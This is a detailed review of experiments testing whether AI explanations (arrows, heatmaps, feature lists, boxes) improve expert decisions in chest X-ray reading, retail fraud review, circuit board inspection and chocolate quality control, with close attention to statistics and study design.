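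The arrows in Gaube and colleagues' study were always right, so the result is closer to an upper limit on how much such marks can add to correct advice than to an estimate of how much they would add in a tool in use. A commercial product trained on images with marked locations may come closer to that limit than these research models would.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the best comparison with real explanations because its participants resembled the group that gained from arrows. They were 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. A real model produced all the explanations, and the researchers selected cases so that its advice was right 70% of the time.

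Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. Participants also took longer with a heatmap, at 39.6 seconds per image compared with 36.0 with the advice alone. These results would be expected if drawn marks make explainable AI look more helpful than it is. But the experiments also differed in how often the advice was wrong, so the quality of the explanations may not be the only reason their results differed.

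The appearance of an explanation may matter too. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, who rated how understandable different explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Boxes averaged 3.67, no explanation 3.24, and heatmaps 2.73. These ratings are opinions rather than measured performance, but they are a reason not to assume that results for arrows or boxes also apply to heatmaps. Gaube and colleagues chose arrows because they considered them typical of existing clinical tools, so for those tools the only doubt is whether the AI's arrows point to the right place.

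When the AI is wrong, explanations made by radiologists also don't set an upper limit on how much AI explanations can help. A real heatmap may highlight an irrelevant part of the image and so reveal the error, whereas a radiologist asked to illustrate a wrong diagnosis can draw a box that looks sensible. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations with many factual errors tended to help people when the advice was wrong and to hurt them when it was right. Radiologists' explanations could therefore do more harm than real ones when a physician needs to disagree with the AI.

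A limit found on one set of X-rays also does not apply to every task. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment gained 4.7 points from real heatmaps, more than the 3.4 points that radiologists gained from perfect arrows, but the heatmap group started from a balanced accuracy of only 79.1%.

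## Fraud analysts given reasons for a risk score

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts compared real AI explanations with the score alone. Both involved the same online retailer, AI model and three analysts, but the first seemed to provide evidence for explanations and the second evidence against them. Jesus and colleagues published the first in 2021. Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several members of the first team, released the second in 2022 and published the final version in 2024.

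### What the analysts do

The retailer's model gives each purchase a fraud risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves most purchases that score below 500 and declines most that score above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, plus a few that other rules flag. For each purchase, they can look through about 112 pieces of information, such as the addresses, the items, the buyer's browser and the card's history.

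The retailer gives analysts the purchases that its model can't clearly classify. Analysts already know that almost all of these score between 500 and 617, so the exact score adds little.

Both experiments tested LIME, SHAP and a third method, TreeInterpreter. The retailer's model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes/no questions about the purchase. TreeInterpreter follows a purchase through every tree and credits each factor with the changes in the prediction that come from questions about it. Analysts saw the six most important factors in the same format for all three methods, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

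The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their factors, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. One factor appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, so an analyst probably learns little from seeing it. The analysts rated LIME below the other two methods for helping them decide quickly.

### The first experiment: a score that seemed to do harm

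Jesus and colleagues picked past purchases from the review band so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts accepted or declined 200 purchases using only the data, 200 using the data and the score, and 300 with each kind of explanation added.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Time per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
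| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made analysts faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, to about the level of a coin toss. Jesus and colleagues count this drop as significant (p = 0.08), using a threshold of 10% rather than the usual 5%.

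Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Pooling the three explanation methods and treating every decision as independent gives a gain of about 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 15. This is only weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers chose the number of purchases to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller but useful gain.

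Some of the differences in accuracy arise because the arms had different shares of frauds. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 purchases with data only, but 104 among 196 with the score. The analysts were much better at approving legitimate purchases than at catching frauds, so the arm with more frauds was harder. Balanced accuracy, which gives frauds and legitimate purchases equal weight, corrects for this and works out at 60.1% with data only, 52.7% with the score and 56.4% to 59.5% with explanations. On this measure, the apparent harm from the score shrinks from 11 points to about 7, and the apparent gain from explanations over the score alone shrinks to between 4 and 7 points.

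Half of the purchases in the sample were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review. With the score, they still approved about 77% of purchases, as if fraud were fairly rare. If they had caught frauds and declined legitimate purchases at the same rates in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. One of the paper's main conclusions, that analysts decide most accurately with data only, would not have held.

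### What the second experiment changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 purchases in each arm, none of which the analysts had seen before. Analysts could now pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In every arm, they rated their confidence and the quality of their information after each decision.

The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One listed randomly chosen factors. The other listed factors that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the purchase time or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

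The biggest change Amarasinghe and colleagues made was to measure success by percent dollar regret instead of accuracy. Percent dollar regret is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions, so a perfect analyst scores 0%. Accuracy counts a $20 purchase the same as a $2,000 one, and wrongly blocking a customer the same as approving a fraudulent purchase.

The calculation starts with what each decision is worth. For a purchase of $100, the paper's figures imply the following:

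- Approving a legitimate purchase brings in $100 now and an expected $300 from the customer's future purchases, so $400 in total.
- Declining a legitimate purchase has a 50% chance of losing the sale, because some customers will pay another way. It also has a 10% chance of losing the future purchases. The expected loss is 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80.
- Declining a fraudulent purchase neither earns nor loses anything.
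- Approving a fraudulent purchase costs $300. This covers the lost item, the refund and the card company's fees, along with longer-term harms such as attracting more fraud.

In general terms:

percent dollar regret = [(β + δλ) × D + α × F] ÷ [(1 + λ) × L]

D is the total value of the legitimate purchases that the analysts declined, F is the total value of the frauds they approved, and L is the total value of all legitimate purchases. The chance of losing the sale is β = 0.5, the chance of losing the customer is δ = 0.1, and the customer's future worth is λ = 3 times the current purchase. The cost of an approved fraud is α = 3 times its value. The paper lists α as −3 because an approved fraud brings in negative revenue, but α must be positive in the paper's formula, which adds up losses.

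In a hypothetical set of 100 purchases of $100 each, 85 are legitimate and 15 are fraudulent. The retailer could earn at most 85 × $400 = $34,000.

| | Legitimate purchases declined | Frauds approved | Accuracy | Money lost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict analyst | 16 | 8 | 76% | $3,680 | 10.8% |
| Lenient analyst | 8 | 10 | 82% | $3,640 | 10.7% |
| Analyst who approves everything | 0 | 15 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

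The lenient analyst is 6 points more accurate than the strict one but saves the retailer only $40, because declining eight fewer legitimate purchases saves $640 and approving two more frauds costs $600. The analyst who approves everything has the highest accuracy but also the highest regret.

Which analyst is more accurate also depends on how common fraud is. If half the purchases were fraudulent and each analyst made each kind of error at the same rate as before, the strict analyst would be right 64% of the time and the lenient one 62%.

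Regret weights each decision by the money involved, so a few expensive frauds can dominate the result. Comparing arms reliably may therefore take many more purchases than it would with an accuracy measure.

### Slower decisions and no clear benefit

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Escalated | Time per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
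| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| Score and random factors | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
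| Score and irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but accuracy in every arm was still below the roughly 85% that an analyst could get by approving everything. Regret hardly changed, because analysts declined fewer legitimate purchases but caught no more frauds, and missing a fraud is the more expensive error.

Adding real explanations to the score made no significant difference to regret, any of the accuracy measures or how often analysts escalated. Most results were worse with explanations. Regret was slightly higher with all three explanation methods, and analysts caught about 40% of frauds, compared with 49% with the score alone. But each arm had only about 75 frauds, so that difference is roughly seven or eight frauds per arm, which could be chance.

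The clearest effect was that analysts worked more slowly. They took 16 seconds longer per purchase with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). The 6-second increase with LIME was not statistically significant.

These times include a penalty of 600 seconds for every escalated purchase, to represent the senior analyst's work. Without the penalty, analysts spent about 38 seconds per purchase with the score alone, 48 with SHAP, 49 with TreeInterpreter and 42 with LIME. So most of the slowdown with SHAP and TreeInterpreter came from analysts taking longer on each purchase, not from extra escalations. At these speeds, an analyst would review about 75 purchases an hour with SHAP and 94 with the score alone.

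The score's measured benefit depends even more on the penalty. Showing the score cut the average time by 28 seconds, but about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations. If a senior review took 5 minutes instead of 10, the measured time saving would be much smaller.

### Analysts felt surer but did no better

The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions when they had only the data. This rose to 24% with the score, and by more than 10 further points with real explanations (p < 0.001). They also rated the information they had more highly. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had only asked the analysts whether the explanations helped, they would probably have concluded that the explanations did.

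The content of the explanations seems to have affected how confident the analysts felt. Practice might explain some of the extra confidence, because the explanations came later in the experiment. But in the placebo arms, which came last, confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone.

The analysts also rated their information as worse with placebo explanations, which listed random or irrelevant factors, than with no explanation, even though the data and score were the same. Laypeople may be easier to satisfy. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, a laboratory study of a food recommendation app, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues found that empty explanations affected trust in much the same way as real ones.

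The analysts' decisions were about as good with the placebos as with the real explanations. Regret was 9.0% with random factors and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% for the real methods. Since the real explanations didn't improve decisions over the score alone, the placebos are mainly useful for interpreting the slowdown. Without the escalation penalty, analysts spent 49 seconds per purchase with random factors and 53 with irrelevant ones, at least as long as with SHAP. Perhaps analysts need about ten seconds to read and dismiss any list of six factors.

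Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts were slower with SHAP than with random factors when the penalty is included (p = 0.08), and escalated more often (p = 0.03). They point out that SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last, and that the analysts may have learned by then to ignore unhelpful lists.

Few researchers use placebos, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), and results from other tasks differ. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged how large a model's error was. Everyone saw a SHAP explanation, and some also saw a written account of it. Accuracy was 45.0% without the written account, 47.9% with it, and 45.8% with an account from a different case. None of these differences was significant. Confidence rose with the real account (p = 0.002) and perhaps with the mismatched one (p = 0.051).

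*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a chess study, found that people who received useful explanations scored higher on puzzles than people who received placebo explanations, although both groups were equally satisfied. The useful explanations may have helped because chess advice can teach a player something to use in the next puzzle. A list of factors behind a risk score shows an analyst what affected the model, which may be of little use for deciding whether a buyer is committing fraud.

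### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues say they reached a "drastically different conclusion" from that of the first experiment, and attribute the change to their more realistic design. They say Jesus and colleagues found that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant, and their results table marks no such difference as significant. Their abstract says that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score but doesn't mention significance, which may have caused the misunderstanding.

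The two experiments therefore agree on the main comparison more than the second paper suggests. Neither found that explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone. What differs is the direction of the results:

| Balanced accuracy | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| Data and score | 52.7% | 68.7% |
| Data, score and real explanation | 56.4% to 59.5% | 63.9% to 65.4% |

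The different fraud rates can't directly account for this reversal, because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the fraud rate. The switch to regret can't account for it either. With 15% fraud and purchases of equal value, the first experiment's error rates give a regret of about 14% for the score alone and about 12% for explanations, so explanations would still have done better.

The reversal comes mainly from the score-only arm, which was the worst in the first experiment and the best in the second. In the first experiment, analysts with the score caught fewer frauds and also declined more legitimate purchases, so they had not simply become stricter or more lenient. They also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, though this was measured on only about 25 shared purchases. An unlucky set of 200 purchases could have produced this result, and would have made whatever came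 next look good by comparison. The analysts may also have still been learning to use the score in that arm. By the second experiment, they had used it for more than a thousand purchases.

The realistic design was still an improvement, because the fraud rate and the choice of measure changed whether the score seemed to help, and a retailer cares about money rather than balanced accuracy. But the evidence doesn't show that the design changes made explanations go from helpful to harmful.

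### Did either experiment isolate the explanation?

Senoner and colleagues list the first experiment among studies whose designs do not isolate the effect of explanations, while Amarasinghe and colleagues say it had the arms needed to do so. These statements can both be true. The experiment compared the score alone with the same kind of score plus an explanation, which the studies of anaesthetists and lung specialists did not. But the arms came in a fixed order and used different purchases, so something other than the explanations could have caused the differences.

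The second experiment has the same weakness. The true slowdown from explanations could be larger than measured if practice made the analysts faster over time, or smaller if they became tired or were slow at first with each new display.

Although purchases were randomly assigned to arms, the arms could still differ considerably in difficulty by chance, because there were 500 purchases of very different values. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data. The fraud model on its own had a regret of 10.2% on the purchases in the TreeInterpreter arm and 16.4% on those in the LIME arm. The analysts' poor result with LIME may therefore be partly due to harder or more expensive purchases. They beat the model by more in the LIME arm than in the TreeInterpreter arm.

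The reanalysis also shows how uncertain the main result is. The 90% confidence interval for regret runs from 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and from 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. Combining these intervals suggests that SHAP changed regret by roughly −2.4 to +3.4 percentage points, so it could have cut the retailer's losses by about a quarter or raised them by more than a third. Although the experiment found no evidence that explanations help, it didn't show that they make no difference.

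The study also had only three analysts, which is very few. Amarasinghe and colleagues used regression to adjust for differences between them, and the slowdowns with SHAP and TreeInterpreter remained. This makes it less likely that an uneven split of the work produced the result, but it doesn't show how other analysts would respond. The researchers reply that these three were all the analysts available for this job. That is a good answer for the retailer, who needs to know whether to show explanations to these people, but a weaker one for anyone running a different fraud team.

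Senoner and colleagues call for future experiments on fraud detection and on methods such as SHAP and LIME. Amarasinghe and colleagues had published such an experiment nine months earlier. An earlier version of the Senoner paper cites that experiment only as an example of how to evaluate explanation methods, so the paper's review of experiments with experts omits its unfavourable result.

### Could the explanations have helped at all?

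The results may have been disappointing because the explanations contained little that could improve a decision. Martin and colleagues tested this with simulated analysts, machine learning models trained to spot fraud from the same information the real analysts saw. Regret was 9.7% with the data and score alone, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP and 10.3% with LIME. The intervals overlap widely, and none of the three explanation methods showed a significant benefit.

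This result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems. A computer program can read all 112 pieces of information at once, so it has little need for a list of the six that matter, but a human with 40 seconds might benefit from being told where to look, even if the list contains nothing new.

When Martin and colleagues removed the purchase data and left only the score and explanation, regret barely changed for TreeInterpreter, at 7.2%, but rose to 9.7% for SHAP and 15.2% for LIME. For TreeInterpreter at least, six factors and a score held nearly all the information that the simulated analysts could use. Showing the explanation in place of most of the data might therefore save analysts reading time. Nobody has tested this on real analysts, and it could be risky, because analysts told the researchers that almost all the information matters to some extent when a purchase is legitimate.

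The analysts suggested something similar in interviews after the second experiment. They wanted the screen to use the explanations to make relevant information more prominent, and to show how the highlighted factors had corresponded to past decisions. They also missed the feedback they get at work. During the experiment they never learned which of their decisions were right, so they couldn't find out when to trust an explanation.

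## Factory inspectors and radiologists given heatmaps

The strongest evidence that explanations help experts comes from two experiments by Senoner and colleagues, one with Siemens factory workers and one with radiologists. They randomly assigned each person to see either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap, and everyone judged the same images. This rules out practice and unequal cases as explanations for the difference between the groups. Both were possible explanations in the fraud experiments, where the same three analysts saw each kind of screen in a fixed order and on different purchases.

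Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy in both experiments. But only the factory workers became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

### The two experiments

At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years of experience judged photographs of 200 circuit boards. They had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board, and could compare each board with a photograph of a faultless one, as they do at work. Twenty-two workers saw only the AI's quality score, and the other 26 also saw a heatmap of suspicious areas.

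In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States judged 50 chest X-rays online. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lung lesion, an abnormal spot or mass that can be a sign of cancer. The AI scored the X-rays on the same scale as in the factory, so a score below 90 flagged a possible lesion. Sixty-one radiologists saw the score alone and 52 saw it with a heatmap. In both experiments, participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often.

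| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Faultless boards approved | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| X-rays: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Lesion-free X-rays identified | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |

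The participants' figures for faultless boards and lesion-free X-rays are calculated from the other published results.

The workers' balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps than with the score alone (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). With the score alone, the average worker found 23 of the 28 defective boards and wrongly rejected about eight faultless ones. With heatmaps, the average worker found 26 and wrongly rejected fewer than one.

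The radiologists gained 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3), entirely on lesion-free X-rays. They reported a lesion on about 14 of these 43 X-rays with the score alone and about 10 with heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues think radiologists are cautious because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The experiment may have encouraged this caution, because a false alarm led to no scan and did not affect the radiologists' pay.

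Heatmaps did not measurably change how long people took to decide. The workers' typical decision took about 5 seconds in both groups, and the radiologists' took between 10 and 11 seconds. However, five of the 28 workers originally in the score-only group ran out of time, compared with one of 28 in the heatmap group. The speed comparison leaves these workers out, so it may miss a benefit of heatmaps for slow workers. The difference in how many ran out of time could also be luck, since chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in five.

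### How reliable are the gains?

Leaving out the workers who ran out of time could have biased the main result too. Senoner and colleagues set their exclusion rules in advance, and in their supplement they repeat the analysis with different combinations of these rules. The workers' gain is between 6.3 and 8.1 points and statistically significant in every version. The radiologists' gain is somewhat less secure, ranging from 4.0 to 5.3 points and losing significance in one version.

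The researchers also used one-sided tests for several comparisons. These tests can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach. This doesn't undermine the main results, because the confidence intervals above are two-sided and exclude zero.

The intervals show how much the results might vary with other workers or radiologists, but not with other images. All the workers judged the same 28 defective boards, and all the radiologists judged the same seven X-rays with lesions. The finding that heatmaps didn't affect lesion detection therefore depends on very few images, even though 113 radiologists took part.

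Three of the paper's five authors also had a commercial interest in the subject. Senoner, Kratzwald and Netland founded EthonAI, which sells AI for detecting manufacturing defects, according to the Swiss news site Startupticker. Siemens says its work with Senoner and Kratzwald led to the company's founding. The researchers registered their hypotheses before running the experiments, which left them less room to pick favourable results, but a replication by an unconnected team would still be valuable.

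The published paper is slightly more cautious than the preprint. In one passage, it says the findings are likely to apply to other visual inspection tasks, where the preprint called them generalizable without qualification. But elsewhere it still says the two experiments demonstrate that the results are generalizable. The preprint said the data would be public, but researchers now have to request it from the authors.

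### Where the extra correct answers came from

According to the preprint's supplement, the AI was wrong about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, with three false alarms and two missed defects or lesions in each set. Multiplying these counts by the published rates at which people followed and overruled the AI's advice gives the number of correct answers that heatmaps added per person.

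| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Extra correct answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers: correct advice followed (195 boards) | 93.5% | 98.6% | +9.9 |
| Workers: wrong advice overruled (5 boards) | 86.4% | 96.9% | +0.5 |
| Radiologists: correct advice followed (45 X-rays) | 72.4% | 82.1% | +4.4 |
| Radiologists: wrong advice overruled (5 X-rays) | 57.7% | 50.8% | −0.3 |

At Siemens, about 95% of the improvement from heatmaps came from workers following correct advice more often. With the score alone, the average worker approved at least four of the 26 defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged, compared with about two with heatmaps. Workers without heatmaps may have seen a low score, searched the board for a few seconds, found nothing and decided that the AI was wrong.

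Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the AI's errors, which is important for safety even though the difference was only half a board. Greater trust in the AI can't alone explain this, because it would have led workers to accept more errors. Workers were better both at accepting the AI's correct judgements and at overruling its wrong ones, so if they behaved the same way, heatmaps would have raised accuracy however often the AI was wrong.

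The evidence on whether heatmaps help workers catch the AI's errors comes from only five boards. Workers with the score alone made 15 mistakes in 110 decisions about these boards, and workers with heatmaps made 4 in 130. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.007), but the test can't show whether workers with heatmaps would do as well if the AI made five different errors. A false alarm caused by a speck of dust, for example, is easy to dismiss once the heatmap highlights the dust.

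The radiologists' results contradict half of what Senoner and colleagues predicted, which was that heatmaps would make experts overrule wrong advice more often. The radiologists overruled it less often with heatmaps. If each decision is treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 1, so the effect on overreliance is uncertain.

The radiologists' extra trust in the AI was still somewhat selective. They rejected 27.6% of correct advice without heatmaps and 17.9% with them, a drop of about a third. Their rejections of wrong advice fell by only about an eighth. Both would have fallen by the same proportion if heatmaps had made the radiologists accept more advice regardless of whether it was right. At these rates, heatmaps would raise accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 42% of the time.

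These rates don't show how many people changed their minds, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the score.

### Did the experts beat the AI?

Experts with the score alone did worse than the AI, and experts with heatmaps did slightly better than it. The factory workers' balanced accuracy was 7 points below the AI's with the score alone and 0.7 points above it with heatmaps. For radiologists, it was 3.1 points below with the score alone and 1.6 points above with heatmaps. Nineteen of the 26 workers with heatmaps beat the AI.

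*Augmented intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article by Senoner and Feuerriegel, presents the Siemens result as a case for combining people with explainable AI instead of replacing them. The result does show that workers could add something to the AI, but they added little on average, and a factory would have to weigh that gain against the cost of having someone inspect every board. When workers saw only the AI's score, the factory would have done better to let the AI decide.

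The radiologists with heatmaps beat the AI alone on balanced accuracy but not on ordinary accuracy. They found about 6.3 of the seven X-rays with lesions, compared with the AI's five, but raised about 10 false alarms instead of three. In balanced accuracy, finding one more X-ray with lesions makes up for about six false alarms. In ordinary accuracy the two count equally, and the radiologists got only about 79% of X-rays right, compared with 90% for the AI. A hospital might well accept the extra false alarms to find more cancers, depending on the cost and risk of the follow-up scans.

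Senoner and colleagues did not include a group working without AI in either experiment, because they wanted as many people as possible in the two groups they most wanted to compare. We therefore don't know whether the score alone helped or hurt the experts. The workers' 88.6% could be an improvement on, say, 80% without AI, or a decline from 92%. The heatmap may also have helped partly by undoing harm from the score.

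### Laypeople judging the same boards

Senoner and colleagues did include an unaided group when they repeated the factory task with online workers. They chose the boards over the X-rays because anyone can compare a board with a photograph of one without defects, while healthy chests differ from one another.

| | No AI | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
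| Defective boards rejected | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The score raised laypeople's balanced accuracy by 9 points, and the heatmap added another 6.3. For the factory workers, the heatmap may have only offset harm done by the score, because they could probably find more defects by themselves and had more to lose by following a score they didn't understand.

Laypeople with heatmaps did about as well as experienced factory workers with the score alone. They also overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 65.8% without heatmaps. So people could benefit from heatmaps without knowing the product, at least when they had a faultless board to compare against.

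This experiment lost many more participants than the others. Of the 861 people who started, 430 remained after the researchers removed those who quit, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or broke other rules. The remaining laypeople were probably more careful than the average online worker. Still, the gain from heatmaps was statistically significant and between 4.8 and 7.2 points under every combination of exclusion rules the researchers tried.

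### How the heatmaps were made

Senoner and colleagues gave the factory AI 200 photographs of faultless boards, 50 for each of the four board types, and no examples of defects. The AI compares each new photograph with these using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and pattern. The quality score is this index rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and a board that scores below 90 counts as defective. This method can detect a kind of defect that nobody has seen before, because anything unusual lowers the score.

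The heatmap shows areas that differ from the faultless boards in yellow, orange or red, and areas that match them in blue. For example, if a component is missing from the top right corner, that corner turns red while the rest of the board stays blue.

The score and the heatmap are closely related. The standard structural similarity index is an average of values calculated for many small patches of the image. If the researchers used this form, the score roughly summarizes the heatmap. A tiny defect could leave the average above 90 and still show up as a red spot, which might be how some workers caught defects that the AI missed.

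Unlike the anomaly heatmaps, which show where a board looks unusual, the X-ray heatmaps show which parts of the image influenced the AI. Those parts may or may not contain the lesion. The AI was a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and a method called Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. Grad-CAM works backwards from the network's output to find which of its internal features raised the estimated chance of a lesion, then colours the parts of the X-ray where those features were active.

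Senoner and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as state of the art for locating findings on chest X-rays. *AutoSIGHT* (2025), a paper on measuring expertise through eye movements, cites a comparison of seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven did poorly compared with human experts. Senoner and colleagues also found that two other methods produced similar heatmaps for their X-rays. This makes it less likely that the heatmaps were specific to Grad-CAM, but all three methods could still highlight the wrong place.

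Grad-CAM can fail in factories too. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that Grad-CAM heatmaps from two neural networks gave essentially no information about where the defects were on silicon wafers, the discs from which computer chips are made. The good results at Siemens may therefore depend on anomaly heatmaps, which are designed to show where a product differs from a faultless one.

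### Is a heatmap an explanation or a pointer?

A heatmap gives the person looking at the screen more information than the score alone. If we divide a board into 64 squares, a score of 62 is compatible with a defect in any of them, while a heatmap can single out one. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps give experts "rich additional information" by making the AI's predictions easier to understand. When they say that the heatmap adds no information "from an AI perspective", they mean only that the score is the same with or without it.

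The heatmap may help because it shows the AI's reason, which the worker can then judge, or only because it shows the worker where to look.

The location of a finding is often treated as part of an AI tool's normal output. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* says that tools for chest X-rays typically show the location of an abnormality and a confidence score. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written guides to explanations, includes a guide to a circuit board heatmap much like the one at Siemens. According to the guide, the heatmap shows where the AI found an anomaly, "not why it occurred or which defect type it is".

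The workers' own ratings also fit the pointer interpretation. On a 7-point scale, their agreement that the AI gave clear explanations averaged 4.6 with the score alone and 5.0 with heatmaps, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rated the AI's performance relative to their expectations at 6.1 with heatmaps and 5.0 without, even though its scores were identical. This evidence is weak because both groups rated the AI about equally useful for their job, and workers who had seen no explanation still gave a fairly high rating for clear explanations, so they may not have understood that question as the researchers did.

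When workers catch the AI's errors, that doesn't show whether they are using the heatmap to judge its reasoning or only to decide where to look. If the AI flags a board because of a speck of dust, a worker who recognizes this can reject its reasoning. But a worwho uses the red patch only as a pointer will also check that spot, find no defect and approve the board.

A third group could help to separate the two interpretations. Its members would see the AI's score and a mark that a person or a separate program had placed on the suspected defect. The mark would not show how the AI reached its score. If this group did as well as the heatmap group, showing people where to look would be enough to produce the heatmap group's gains. Radiologists drew arrows of this kind for Gaube and colleagues' experiment, and the arrows produced gains of a similar size, but the tasks and measures were too different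 for a direct comparison.

The heatmap helps under either interpretation, so the difference may not matter to a factory manager, but it affects how far the result applies. Senoner and colleagues suggest that their findings show broad benefits of making algorithms transparent. If the heatmaps helped by showing people where to look, the findings support marking suspicious areas in images but provide little evidence about whether listing the factors behind a risk score helps.

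### When the highlight is in the wrong place

If a heatmap works as a pointer, its value should depend on whether it points to the right place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this in two experiments with a simulated chocolate factory. Each experiment had 30 participants, recruited through a university, who had up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one.

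Before each mould, participants read whether the AI had judged the chocolate faulty or okay. In half of the trials with AI, a red box also marked the suspected fault whenever the AI had found one. The researchers wrote the AI's verdicts and placed the boxes so they could compare people's errors in five situations. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, and the second used only small fractures, the hardest kind to see.

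| Situation | Share of moulds | Errors in first experiment, without and with boxes | Errors in second experiment, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds the fault, box in the right place | 47% | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| AI says "faulty" correctly, box in the wrong place | 10% | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| AI misses the fault, no box | 10% | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
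| AI raises a false alarm, box on an intact bar | 10% | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
| AI correctly says "okay", no box | 23% | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |
| All moulds | 100% | 14.3% → 8.7% | 24.3% → 12.5% |

Overall, boxes made people faster and more accurate in both experiments. Boxes greatly reduced errors when they marked the fault, but increased errors when the AI correctly detected a fault and the box was in the wrong place. The differences in the other three situations were not statistically significant.

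When the AI's "faulty" label was correct but its box was misplaced, participants who saw an intact bar in the box often concluded that the AI was wrong. The harm did not come from overreliance, since anyone who blindly trusted the label would have been right, but from misplaced boxes leading participants to reject correct advice.

Eye tracking supports this account. When the box was in the wrong place, participants in the second experiment searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds and looked at the actual fault in 54% of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% without boxes. Müller and colleagues point out that this shortcut may be reasonable when checking all 81 bars takes a lot of effort.

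The same shortcut works well for false alarms, because if the box contains an intact bar and the mould has no fault, a person who quickly approves it is right. In the second experiment, boxes cut the time people spent on false alarms from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds without increasing errors. Müller and colleagues think this worked because an intact bar is easy to recognise. In radiology or airport security, the highlighted area may contain something ambiguous that the highlight makes look more suspicious.

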